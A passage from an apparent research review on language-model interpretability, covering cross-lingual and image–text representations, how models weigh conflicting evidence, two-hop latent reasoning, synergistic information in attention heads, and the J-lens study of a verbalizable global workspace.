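| 48 images of two colours, in Chameleon | Word for a third colour, minus the old colour | The model names the new colour and the unchanged one | Over 80% at the best layer |
| 1,000 animal sounds, in SALMONN | Name of another animal, minus the original | A different answer to whether the animal is a mammal | Probabilities shifted in the predicted direction |

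This is good evidence that the similarities affect behaviour, but some of the results show less than they seem to. Once the model has written 4=1+2, the correct continuation is "+1" regardless of how the 2 got there, so the "+1" doesn't show that the intervention changed the model's reasoning. The more informative result is that a vector made from number words could change a digit.

The colour experiment controls for the possibility that the inserted word simply made the model more likely to say that word, which should have affected the model's answers about both colours. The result suggests that later layers can use the vector for an English word in place of a visual one, but it does not show how closely the original visual activation resembled the word's vector.

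### Features that languages share

Whole activations can be similar for many reasons, so measuring their similarity doesn't show which parts they share. Anthropic divides activations into *features*, patterns that correspond to something recognisable, such as smallness. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness become active. These activate a representation of largeness, which the model then expresses in the language of the question.

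The researchers checked this by replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" from an English prompt. The model then gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the question, including French and Chinese. They could also make it give a synonym instead of an opposite, but only by setting the synonym features to about six times their usual strength. The features they identified may therefore account for only part of the process.

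To estimate how common shared features are, Anthropic compared paragraphs with their translations among English, French and Chinese. For each layer, the researchers divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either, and used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. This suggests that sharing increases with model size, but the comparison covers only two models, and we can't tell from the ratio how large either proportion was. The method also captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even for short prompts.

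### An amodal hub or an English pivot?

The English words in the middle layers have at least two explanations. The model may use English as a *pivot*, converting a Chinese sentence into something like English, working with that, and converting the result back. The middle-layer state would then be modality-like, because its format depends on one language. Alternatively, the state may be amodal but closer to English words than to words in other languages, because the model learned most of its concepts from English text.

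The logit lens cannot distinguish these explanations because it expresses every activation as tokens. Even a perfectly amodal representation of a flower would appear as a word, probably "flower" in a mostly English model. Wendler and colleagues favour the view that the model uses concepts biased towards English. Anthropic's researchers reached a similar view of Haiku, in which the shared features are multilingual but have stronger direct connections to English output words.

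Ambiguous words could provide a better test. English uses "bank" for both a financial institution and the side of a river, while Chinese uses 银行 for the first and 河岸 for the second. If the middle layers convert both Chinese words into the English word "bank", their activations should be more similar than those of comparable pairs of Chinese words with different English translations. Only a positive result would tell us much, because a model could translate into English internally and still use context to distinguish the two senses of "bank".

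How important English appears to be also depends on the method. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied several methods to the same activations in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The logit lens gave English a high probability. The *tuned lens*, which first adjusts a middle-layer activation to resemble a final one, favoured the language of the task. So did a method that fits a cluster to each language's activations and calculates which cluster a new activation probably belongs to.

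Neither alternative is clearly more accurate. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final activation, so it may hide an intermediate English stage, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The clusters may reflect differences in script or tokenization as well as language. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that these methods reveal different aspects of how models process languages and do not confirm a single internal language. All of the methods give probabilities over a list of languages, so an activation that belongs to no language would at best produce an even spread across the list.

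They also found that English was less prominent in more multilingual models. Llama-2 gave English words a high probability even while translating between two other languages. Apertus, one of the most multilingual models they tested, moved to the target language sooner.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers cut the reasoning short at different points to see how early the models could give the right answer. The models' internal predictions developed in broadly the same way across 11 languages and resembled those for English, although the models were less likely to reach the right answer early in languages with little training data. The researchers interpret this as an English-centred pathway, but we would expect much the same result from an amodal one.

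Some models use English as a pivot in the text they write. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied agents, or models that can use tools, and took away their translation tool. In length-matched results, removing the tool lowered agreement between languages in the three models that relied heavily on English, but not in the fourth. When told to reason in the language of the task, models complied less than 1 percent of the time. However, these results concern written steps, and a model could translate a question into English in its writing whatever the format of its activations.

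### The gap between images and text

Image and text vectors often occupy separate regions of a model's activation space. This *modality gap* can exist alongside the results of Wu and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict. In a hypothetical model whose activations have only three numbers, the first two could represent whether a tower is beside a bridge or a railway station, and the third whether the input is a photograph or a caption.

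| Input | Activation | Cosine with the photograph of the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the bridge | (1, 0, 3) | 1 |
| Caption about the bridge | (1, 0, −3) | −0.8 |
| Caption about the station | (0, 1, −3) | −0.9 |
| Photograph of the station | (0, 1, 3) | 0.9 |

The photograph of the bridge is closer to its own caption than to the other caption, so it passes the relative test for shared representation. But it is much closer to the photograph of the station than to either caption. The relative test doesn't detect this gap between photographs and captions because it compares only the distances to the two captions, and both include the gap.

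In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) followed image and text activations through the 18 layers of a small Google model, PaliGemma-3B. Text activations changed sharply at layer 7, while image activations changed little before about layer 11. They then copied activations from layers 2 to 4 into layers 15 to 17 and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical. The average divergence was 34.2 for text and 0.2 for images. They conclude that images keep nearly the same format throughout, and that the model retrieves information from them late.

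Alternatively, the model may have already moved the information it needed from the image positions to the text positions by layer 15. Changing the image positions in later layers would then have little effect, whatever the format of the changes. However, the model attended to the image most in the last layers, which is evidence against this explanation. The experiments mostly used one model and 100 to 200 images, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

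Shanbhag and colleagues also point out that an image has already passed through a visual encoder when it reaches the language model, whereas text acquires much of its meaning inside the model. Earlier work found that image vectors at the first layer resemble text activations from later layers. If so, comparing an image and its caption at the same layer may underestimate how similar their representations are.

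The gap also appears in performance. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in questions with images of the same things, and accuracy fell in every model, by 13.5 percentage points with one image and around 20 with more. The longer input does not explain the drop, because length alone changed accuracy by no more than one point.

Models can do worse with images than with text for reasons other than the format of their representations. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) gave models the same text either as tokens or as a picture. Models wrote much shorter answers when given the picture, and often skipped the step-by-step working. After the researchers fine-tuned them on pictures paired with the reasoning that models had produced from ordinary text, their accuracy on pictures matched or exceeded their accuracy on text. The models could probably already represent most of the text in the pictures, but had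 not reasoned about it as they did when given tokens.

Other studies compare separately trained models. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that models trained on very different data converge on a shared representation of reality. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues instead that models of images and other inputs converge on the structure of language. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) proposes a hierarchy in which languages and modalities share the most abstract levels but differ at lower levels, such as vocabulary and simple grammar. It notes that multilingual models retain information about the language alongside the shared concepts. Such a model would be neither fully amodal nor fully modality-like, and the degree of sharing could vary by layer. But two models can have similarly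 structured representations even if neither uses a common format for its own inputs.

### Facts that models recall in only one language

A model with a single store of facts and reliable access to it would answer a question correctly in every language it knew, or in none. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) asked models about regional facts in English and in the original language of the question. When a frontier model was right in only one of the two, it was the original language 61 to 73 percent of the time. For open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the range was 36 to 61 percent. These figures don't show how often a model was right in only one language. They do give some reason to doubt that models always work through English, because English questions should then need the least conversion, yet they were often the ones models got wrong.

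A model that gives the same answer in two languages may have stored the fact separately for each. *Skill Issue* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that this happens often. *ECLeKTic* (2025) uses questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. If a model answers such a question correctly in another language, it is less likely to be relying on a separate copy, although it could have learned the fact in that language from a source outside Wikipedia.

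The fact may also be in a common store that some questions fail to reach. *PolyFact* (2026) summarises studies that traced failures to converting the prompt into the shared representation and to converting that representation into the right words. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites evidence that models more often fail to recall a fact than to store it, and that knowledge transfers best between languages with the same script. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) found that searching for an answer through several languages improved recall in every model it evaluated. This shows that the models had stored more than a single prompt could retrieve, but the facts could be in a common store or in separate ones.

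Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested 12 models on 2,619 facts in 17 languages. For each pair of languages, they measured consistency as the share of facts recalled in at least one language that the model recalled in both. They also tested how well the model translated the names in those facts. Across language pairs, consistency had a correlation above 0.7 with accurate translation of the subject, such as "France" in a question about its capital. Some pairs had accurate translation without consistent recall, but the opposite was rare. The correlation could arise simply because a model that is good at two languages does well on both measures. However, adding the subject's English name to prompts in other languages improved recall and consistency, so the names seem to be at least part of the reason recall is inconsistent.

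A model's answers can disagree across languages even when no fact is missing. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled answers repeatedly in six languages and found that they remained substantially inconsistent. Its example is a public figure with two nationalities, for whom a model may strongly prefer the one best known in the English-speaking world. To measure what the model takes to be true, a researcher would need to know whether it had two conflicting beliefs or one belief that it expressed incompletely.

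### Similarity without integration

Most of these experiments gave the model one source at a time, so they cannot show whether it combines information from different sources. The two-colour images contained two pieces of information, but the model could name each colour separately.

A common format would make it easier for a model to combine facts learned in different languages, because the same layers could work with a fact from either language, but those layers would still have to combine them. Suppose a model learned from Chinese text that a certain bridge opened in 1890, and an English prompt says that the tower beside it is ten years older. To work out that the tower dates from 1880, the model has to recall the bridge's date from the English prompt and then subtract ten. Similar activations for the bridge in the two languages don't guarantee that it will do either.

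## Do models combine evidence from different sources, or choose between them?

A model may also receive conflicting evidence. Suppose a caption suggests that the tower is older than the bridge, but the stonework in a photograph suggests the opposite. A model that combines its sources would reach a judgement that reflects both, while a model that chooses between them would follow only the caption or only the photograph. The two models could give the same answers on average.

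### Adding log odds

Bayes' rule specifies how confident a model should be. The *odds* of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each source has a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of getting that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. If the sources make their errors independently, the final odds O are the starting odds O₀ multiplied by both ratios, so the logarithms add:

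log O = log O₀ + log L₁ + log L₂.

Suppose the model starts with even odds that the tower is older, the caption favours this claim by 4 to 1, and the photograph counts against it by 2 to 1. The final odds should be 1 × 4 × ½ = 2, or 2 to 1, a probability of 67 percent.

A model that always chose one source could produce the same figure. The caption alone would justify a probability of 80 percent, and the photograph alone 33 percent. If the model followed the caption on five in seven trials and the photograph on the rest, its average would also be 67 percent. A model that combines the sources would give about 67 percent every time, while one that chooses would give 80 percent on some trials and 33 percent on others. Researchers therefore need the probabilities from individual trials, across different wordings and orders of the sources, as well as the average.

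Sources that agree provide another test. If the photograph had favoured the claim by 2 to 1, the final odds should be 8 to 1, or 89 percent. A model that only chose between the sources could never be more than 80 percent confident, because neither source alone justifies more than that.

### Images against text

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, ran a test of this kind on four models. They used 2,765 questions, each with a passage and an image that supported different answers. For example, one passage describes a grey sky, while its image shows a blue one. They blurred the images and replaced random words in the passages, with six levels of damage to each, and computed the log odds between the two answers for all 36 combinations.

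They also measured the log odds with only the passage, only the image, and neither. Subtracting the last of these from the first two gives the evidence from the text, e_T, and from the image, e_V. They then predicted the log odds s for both sources together as

s = π₀ + β_T e_T + β_V e_V,

where π₀ is the log odds with neither source, and the weights β_T and β_V are constant for each model and set of questions. For an ideal observer with independent sources, both weights would be 1.

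Barua and colleagues fitted the weights to cases where at most one source was damaged, then tested them on new questions where both were. The formula explained 80 to 86 percent of the variance in three models, and 69 percent in Google's Gemma 3. A rule in which the model follows the more confident source explained 22 to 35 percentage points less of the variance. The weights also worked almost unchanged for other kinds of damage, such as blacking out part of the image.

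This comparison somewhat favours combination, because the formula has two fitted weights and the choosing rule has none. With both weights set to 1, addition beats choosing by only about 3 to 11 points. A choosing rule with a fitted bias, such as one that follows the image unless the text evidence is much stronger, might do better. Still, letting the effect of the text depend on the image improved the predictions by at most 0.1 points. A weighted sum therefore seems to describe these models well, although the weights are not the ones Bayes' rule requires.

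The formula also helps explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether models trust text or images more. With undamaged inputs, the text provided 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, probably because it states the answer outright. Qwen3.5 gave text only 0.56 to 0.68 times as much weight as images, but on questions about real-world scenes it still leaned towards the text because the text evidence was nearly three times as strong. Counting how often the model follows each source would therefore make it look biased towards text, even though it gives images more weight.

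When the sources give estimates of a quantity, the ideal observer takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on how variable each source's errors are:

w_text = (1/σ²_text) / (1/σ²_text + 1/σ²_image).

If the errors from the image have twice the standard deviation of those from the text, for example, the image should get a weight of one fifth. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, asked nine models to estimate positions, lengths and distances from text, images or both. When estimating the lengths of lines, many of the models gave a blurred image less weight. GPT-5 Mini estimated distances in a maze almost perfectly from text alone, but gave the image too much weight when it had both.

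Llama-4 Maverick made smaller errors than the ideal weighted average. Ma and colleagues suggest that it combines the sources in a more sophisticated, non-linear way. Another possibility is that it can tell which source is more accurate on each trial and chooses that one, which would also beat an average with constant weights.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gave six models an image and a verbal cue that disagreed slightly about where a marker was. In all six, the weight on the image rose when the image became more reliable. The mean weight ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, compared with an ideal of 0.15 to 0.54. A weight of 0.01 amounts to ignoring the image. A weight of 0.4 could mean that the model averaged the two cues or that it copied the image on 40 percent of trials. Individual estimates that fell between the two cues would point to averaging.

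### Combination in the final step

A model whose log odds add need not have an internal state that represents the combined judgement. The model's final matrix contains a vector for each token. If two answers A and B are single tokens with vectors w_A and w_B, and h is the activation after the last layer, then, leaving aside some rescaling, the log odds between them are

(w_A − w_B) · h.

The vector h is the sum of everything the layers have added, so it might include a vector t that depends only on the caption and a vector v that depends only on the photograph. The log odds would then include (w_A − w_B) · t + (w_A − w_B) · v. The evidence would add exactly as Bayes' rule requires, but t and v would remain separate until the model scored the words. The model would integrate the evidence only in a limited sense, because no earlier step could use the combined judgement to infer anything else.

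Studies of the components that select between sources are broadly compatible with this picture. Each attention layer has several *heads*, which work in parallel and each add a vector to the stream. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-VL 100 images with conflicting captions and asked it to report the contents of either the image or the caption. The researchers then multiplied the output of one head at a time by numbers from −10 to 10 and measured how well the model reported the right source. Barua and colleagues cite this as one of the studies that traced a preference for one modality to specific components. But the researchers told the model which source to report, so these heads may help it follow that instruction without weighing the evidence.

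*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) examined how models handle images that conflict with what they learned in training. A small set of attention heads in the upper layers determined which source the model followed. Attention generally pushed the output toward the image, while the MLPs pushed it toward the stored knowledge. This looks more like a competition between separate contributions than a single state formed from both. However, the paper used the logit lens, which would tend to show competition between words even if the model had combined some of the information earlier.

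Models often follow the image in such conflicts. In a second experiment in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, models were shown things in unexpected colours. When the image was clear, they reported the colour in it 64 to 79 percent of the time. We cannot tell from these percentages alone whether a model combined its sources or switched between them.

### Prompts against training

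A text prompt can also contradict a stored belief, for example by stating that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that when a model has both the prompt and its own trained answer available, the odds that it follows the prompt fall by 31 to 40 percent for each unit of *log-popularity*, a logarithmic measure of how well known the fact is. If a model follows the prompt 80 percent of the time for an obscure fact (odds of 4 to 1), a 35 percent fall in the odds would lower that to about 72 percent (2.6 to 1) for a fact one unit higher in log-popularity.

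So stored beliefs have more influence when the model has probably seen them more often in training. But this influence shows up only in how often models follow the prompt. Models could produce that pattern by weighing the prompt against the strength of the stored belief, or by always choosing one source outright and choosing their training more often for famous facts. The paper also reports that when two passages in a prompt conflict, models prefer the one that agrees with what they learned in training, so stored beliefs can affect which of two other sources a model follows.

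Researchers have identified "memory heads", which mainly recall facts from training, and "context heads", which mainly bring in information from the prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* notes that these are the heads' main functions, not their only ones. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes a study by Li and colleagues (2025) in which heads switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. Changing one head therefore may not reliably make a model follow the prompt or its training. The effect of changing several heads together also did not always equal the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that heads contribute less independently than in the simple sum t + v above.

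Some of the better evidence for a common scale comes from combining a prompt with an intervention. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats the examples in a prompt as evidence for one concept over another. If N examples were fully independent, the log odds would grow in proportion to N, but they grew more slowly, in proportion to N^(1−α). With α = 0.5, 16 examples would provide four times as much evidence as one.

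The researchers also *steered* the model by adding a vector for the concept to its activations. The model needed fewer examples to reach the same probability with positive steering, and more with negative steering. Steering thus had much the same effect as changing the amount of evidence in the prompt, which suggests that both affect the same quantity inside the model. We can't tell from this whether a photograph or a stored belief would affect that quantity too.

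### Joining two facts

A model with conflicting sources can always answer from just one of them, but a *two-hop* question requires the model to combine two facts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the example of asking which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. If it writes "86" first, it can read the number as part of its input. Without written reasoning, it has to combine the two facts in its activations.

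A model can correctly answer a question that requires two facts without combining them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the United States because her name and the country so often appear together. They therefore exclude questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

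Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by fine-tuning four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training also included two-hop questions and answers about 450 other sets of people and cities, so the models could learn to combine such facts. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born.

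| Where the model gets the two facts | Accuracy without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Both newly learned, in separate documents | At chance |
| Both newly learned, in the same documents | Above zero |
| Both in the prompt, among unrelated facts | Above zero |
| One newly learned, one from original training | About 20% |

The models could recall the separate facts, and did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote out their reasoning. They failed only when they had to connect the facts internally. The success with documents that contain both facts is the least convincing, because the model may have learned to associate Russ with Showing. In the experiment in the last row, Llama 3 8B learned facts such as the favourite programming languages of invented people, and had to answer questions about who created those languages. It could not have seen the invented person and the creator together,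 so it must have joined the facts on at least some trials. It answered about 65 percent of the questions about the original facts correctly when asked directly, so even here it often failed to use what it knew.

One explanation for these failures is the order of the layers. For each token, the model goes through its layers once, from first to last. Suppose it can look up Russ's spouse only in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace only in layer 10. By the time it has found Hay, it has already passed the layer where it could look up Hay's birthplace, Showing. Writing "Hay" solves this because the model then starts again from the first layer.

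This cannot be the whole explanation. If the model stored facts in random layers, half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50 percent. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first fact into layers 0 to 12 and the second into layers 12 to 24, but performance remained close to chance. They suggest that the model represents Hay in one way when it is about to output "Hay" and in another when it uses Hay to look up a second fact. The result of the first step would then be in the wrong format for the second.

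Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found support for a similar explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. The training data stated every fact on its own, but used only some of them in two-hop questions. The model then answered new two-hop questions correctly if their second fact had appeared in two-hop questions during training, even if their first fact had not. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance.

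By layer 5, the model had found the entity that links the two facts. When the researchers replaced the activation for this entity with one for the same entity from a different fact, the model could usually still answer, so the activations were largely interchangeable between contexts. The problem seems to have been in the upper layers. When the model learned a single fact, its lower layers found the answer by layer 5, so the upper layers only had to convert it into an output and never learned to look up something about an entity.

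Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving the upper layers the missing facts as activations, which substantially improved performance. Using the same four layers twice, so that the result of the first lookup went back through the layers that store facts, led to good performance on every kind of two-hop question. The model is small and artificial, but it shows that a network can have a shared representation of an entity and still fail to integrate facts about it. The result might also explain why Llama 3 could use facts from its original training. Ordinary text would have given it many chances to use a fact such as who created a programming language in a longer inference, though Balesni and colleagues did not test this.

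Models can also fail to combine two facts when both are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) used short prompts with the birth years of three people, plus statements that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. When asked for the birth year of one of the second three, transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right about half the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of this advantage.

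More capable models can do better. On two-hop questions about real facts, Redwood Research found that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent correctly and Claude Opus 4 answered 31 percent. With three hops, the figures fell to 34 and 7 percent. Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so this ability doesn't improve with every new model. Models can sometimes combine stored beliefs without writing anything down, but much less reliably than they can recall them.

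### Information that neither source has alone

Combining two sources can also provide information that neither provides alone. Suppose two switches control a light, which is on when exactly one switch is up (a relation called *exclusive or*). If the switch positions are random and independent, seeing one switch gives you no information about the light, but seeing both lets you work out whether it is on. The information about the light is entirely *synergistic*, meaning it is available only from the two sources together.

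*Partial information decomposition* divides the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, carry about a target Y into redundant information (R), which either source provides; unique information (U₁ and U₂), which only one provides; and synergistic information (S). Writing I for mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another,

I(Y; X₁, X₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S,

I(Y; X₁) = R + U₁, and I(Y; X₂) = R + U₂.

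For the light, the first quantity is 1 bit and the last two are 0, so S = 1 bit. A caption and a photograph that both show whether the light is on would be redundant.

The log-odds formula would fail for the switches. Each switch by itself leaves the odds for the light even, so adding their evidence would give a probability of 50 percent, however well the model read both. The formula worked well for Barua and colleagues perhaps partly because each of their sources supported an answer by itself, and the task required nothing that only the two sources together could reveal.

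Synergy is difficult to measure in general. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that ordinary measures of information mix redundancy with synergy. From the equations above, I(Y; X₁) + I(Y; X₂) − I(Y; X₁, X₂) equals R − S, so a result of zero could mean that both are absent or that both are equally large. The three equations also have four unknowns, so researchers have to define one of them, usually redundancy, and the amount of synergy they find depends on that definition.

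### A synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, looked for synergy between the parts of a model. They recorded how strongly each attention head was active while a model wrote 100 tokens in response to a prompt. For each pair of heads, they measured how much information about the pair's next state was available only from both heads together, and how much was available from either head alone. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, which activates only some of its subnetworks, called experts, for each token, they used pairs of experts instead of heads.

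In models from four families, synergy was most prominent in the middle layers, and redundancy in the early and late ones. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle region a *synergistic core* and compare it to areas of the human brain associated with complex thought and the global workspace. Pythia-1B did not show this pattern at the start of training but developed it gradually, so the way transformers process text does not alone explain it.

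Disabling the most synergistic heads changed the models' output more than disabling heads at random. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads also lowered scores on a mathematics test more than adding it to random heads or to the most redundant ones. The researchers also trained only half of the heads in a small mathematics model. With reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, training the more synergistic half improved the model most. When the model learned from example solutions, it made no significant difference which half they trained.

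These are good reasons to think that the middle layers matter for difficult tasks, but the evidence that they integrate *beliefs* is much weaker. The two "sources" measured are attention heads rather than facts or inputs, and both heads could be processing the same sentence. The researchers also reduced each head's output to a single number, the length of its vector. If a head switched from representing "east" to representing "west", its output could stay the same length, and the measure would not detect the change. The analysis also left out the MLPs, which probably store many of the facts a model would need to integrate.

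Studying only pairs of units is also a limitation. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) notes that a full decomposition over all the units is computationally intractable. If a light is on when an odd number of three switches are up, no pair of switches provides any information about the light, so a study of pairs would miss the relationship entirely. To show that a model integrates beliefs, researchers could instead treat a caption and a photograph as the sources, choose a target that depends on both, and look for an activation that carries the synergistic information.

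### The same inference with different content

If a model has combined two facts by working out how they are related, it should be able to draw the same inference about other things. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tested this with everyday situations. For example, if Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali. The same is true of a painting. Many psychologists would explain such inferences by a structured world model, which represents "north of" the same way for any objects.

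Neither people nor language models were this consistent. Among 142 people, average accuracy was 64 percent for directions to distant places such as cities, but 58 percent for nearby objects such as paintings. The 46 language models had broadly similar patterns of errors. In the most striking example, something hot is on a table while Ali turns on the stove. 79 percent of people correctly answered that it would get colder when it was coffee, but fewer than 1 percent did when it was stew.

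To find out what causes this in a model, Studdiford and Lupyan replaced the outputs of individual attention heads with those from a slightly different prompt. Some heads mainly affected the answer when the relation changed, such as from "north" to "south", and others when irrelevant content changed, such as from a painting to a mountain. Disabling the content-sensitive heads reduced the similarity between the model's answers and people's more than disabling random or relation-sensitive heads did. It also reduced accuracy more, though the evidence for this was weaker.

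Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models have both abstract and content-sensitive representations, but that the content-sensitive ones mainly cause the models' human-like answers. This conclusion may not apply to the most accurate models. The main model in these experiments, gemma-4-12b, was right only 61 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were right 90 and 87 percent of the time, and gave less human-like answers.

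A model that is sensitive to content may still be integrating evidence. Someone who reads about stew and a stove may reasonably suspect that Ali is going to heat the stew, even though it is on the table. A model that answers "warmer" could be combining the prompt with what it learned about stews in training, but giving too much weight to what it learned in training. Researchers could distinguish this from simple association by strengthening the evidence in the prompt, for example by adding that nobody moves the stew, and checking whether the probability of "colder" rises gradually.

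## Do language models have a common workspace?

The small network that Zhang and colleagues trained could find the entity linking two facts, but its upper layers had not learned to use that entity to look up the second fact. A workspace might prevent such failures by keeping intermediate results in one format that many later steps can read. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that Anthropic's Claude models have something like this. They first looked for states that a model is disposed to put into words, then tested whether those states also have the properties that global workspace theory attributes to a workspace, such as supporting reasoning and supplying information to many different processes.

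### The J-lens

The logit lens reads an activation from an earlier layer as if the later layers made no difference. But those layers may change which direction represents a concept, so the logit lens often produces nonsense for activations far from the output. The *J-lens*, short for Jacobian lens, corrects for this by estimating what the later layers do.

Suppose we change the activation at layer ℓ and position t very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors at position t and every later position. A matrix called the *Jacobian* describes this effect. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in a final vector changes as one number in the activation changes. Since the rates vary with the text, Gurnee and colleagues average them over positions and 1,000 prompts that resemble training text:

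J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where E is the average over prompts, over positions t, and over positions t′ from t onwards. A direction that makes a model say "basketball" only in one peculiar sentence will have little effect on average. A direction that makes it say "basketball" whenever the occasion arises will have much more.

To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's usual last steps:

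lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

Here norm rescales the vector, W_U is the model's final matrix, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, gives the logit lens.

Anthropic also invited responses from outside experts and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one response, Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, explains why it helps to include later tokens. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves many facts about him, including his sport, before it is clear which will be needed. The word "basketball" is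 unlikely to come next but quite likely to come up soon.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the methods on six kinds of prompt with a known but unstated intermediate step. The J-lens found the step more reliably than the logit lens on all six, though its advantage on two-hop questions was modest. The tuned lens did worse than both because it tended to give the eventual output rather than the intermediate step.

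At each layer ℓ, every token has its own J-lens vector, which is a row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so combining enough of these vectors can produce practically any activation. The *J-space* contains only the activations that can be produced by adding positive multiples of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. For example, if activations had only two numbers and we could use only one of three J-lens vectors at a time, the J-space would be three rays from the origin rather than the whole plane. An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to it, and the remainder is what is left after subtracting that component.

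### Swapping one concept for another

The J-lens is also useful for interventions. To exchange a concept s for another concept t, the researchers put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix V = [v_s v_t] and calculate how much of each the activation contains:

c = V⁺h,

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. They then exchange the two amounts, an operation written σ:

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c).

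An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would now have 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The part of the activation at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was prompted to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Its answer was soccer, but replacing the "Soccer" vector with the "Rugby" vector changed the answer to rugby. Across 14 categories, the swapped-in concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 88 percent of trials. This is partly expected, because the method selects vectors for their effect on the model's output.

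To check whether other parts of the activation could do the same, the researchers made a vector for each concept without using the J-lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space component, which accounted for 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and a remainder. But when they scaled both parts to the same size, swapping the J-space component put the new concept in the top five in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5 percent. The 5 percent fell to zero when they held the relevant J-lens amounts at their original values, so the remainder had apparently worked by changing the J-space in later layers.

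The J-space can also contain concepts that the model doesn't say. Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the copying, the J-lens gave "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. Concepts appeared in the J-space most often when models were told to think about them, less often when models were told to ignore them, and least often when the prompt gave no instruction. Nanda was surprised that such instructions work and has no good explanation of how they do.

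The reasoning results are more important because the definition of the J-lens doesn't guarantee them. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. "Spider" appears in the J-lens while the model processes the prompt, and swapping it for "ant" changes the answer to 6. On 50 two-hop prompts like this one, swapping the intermediate concept produced the matching answer in 54 percent of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers found a similar pattern when they split a probe for the intermediate concept into its J-space component and the remainder.

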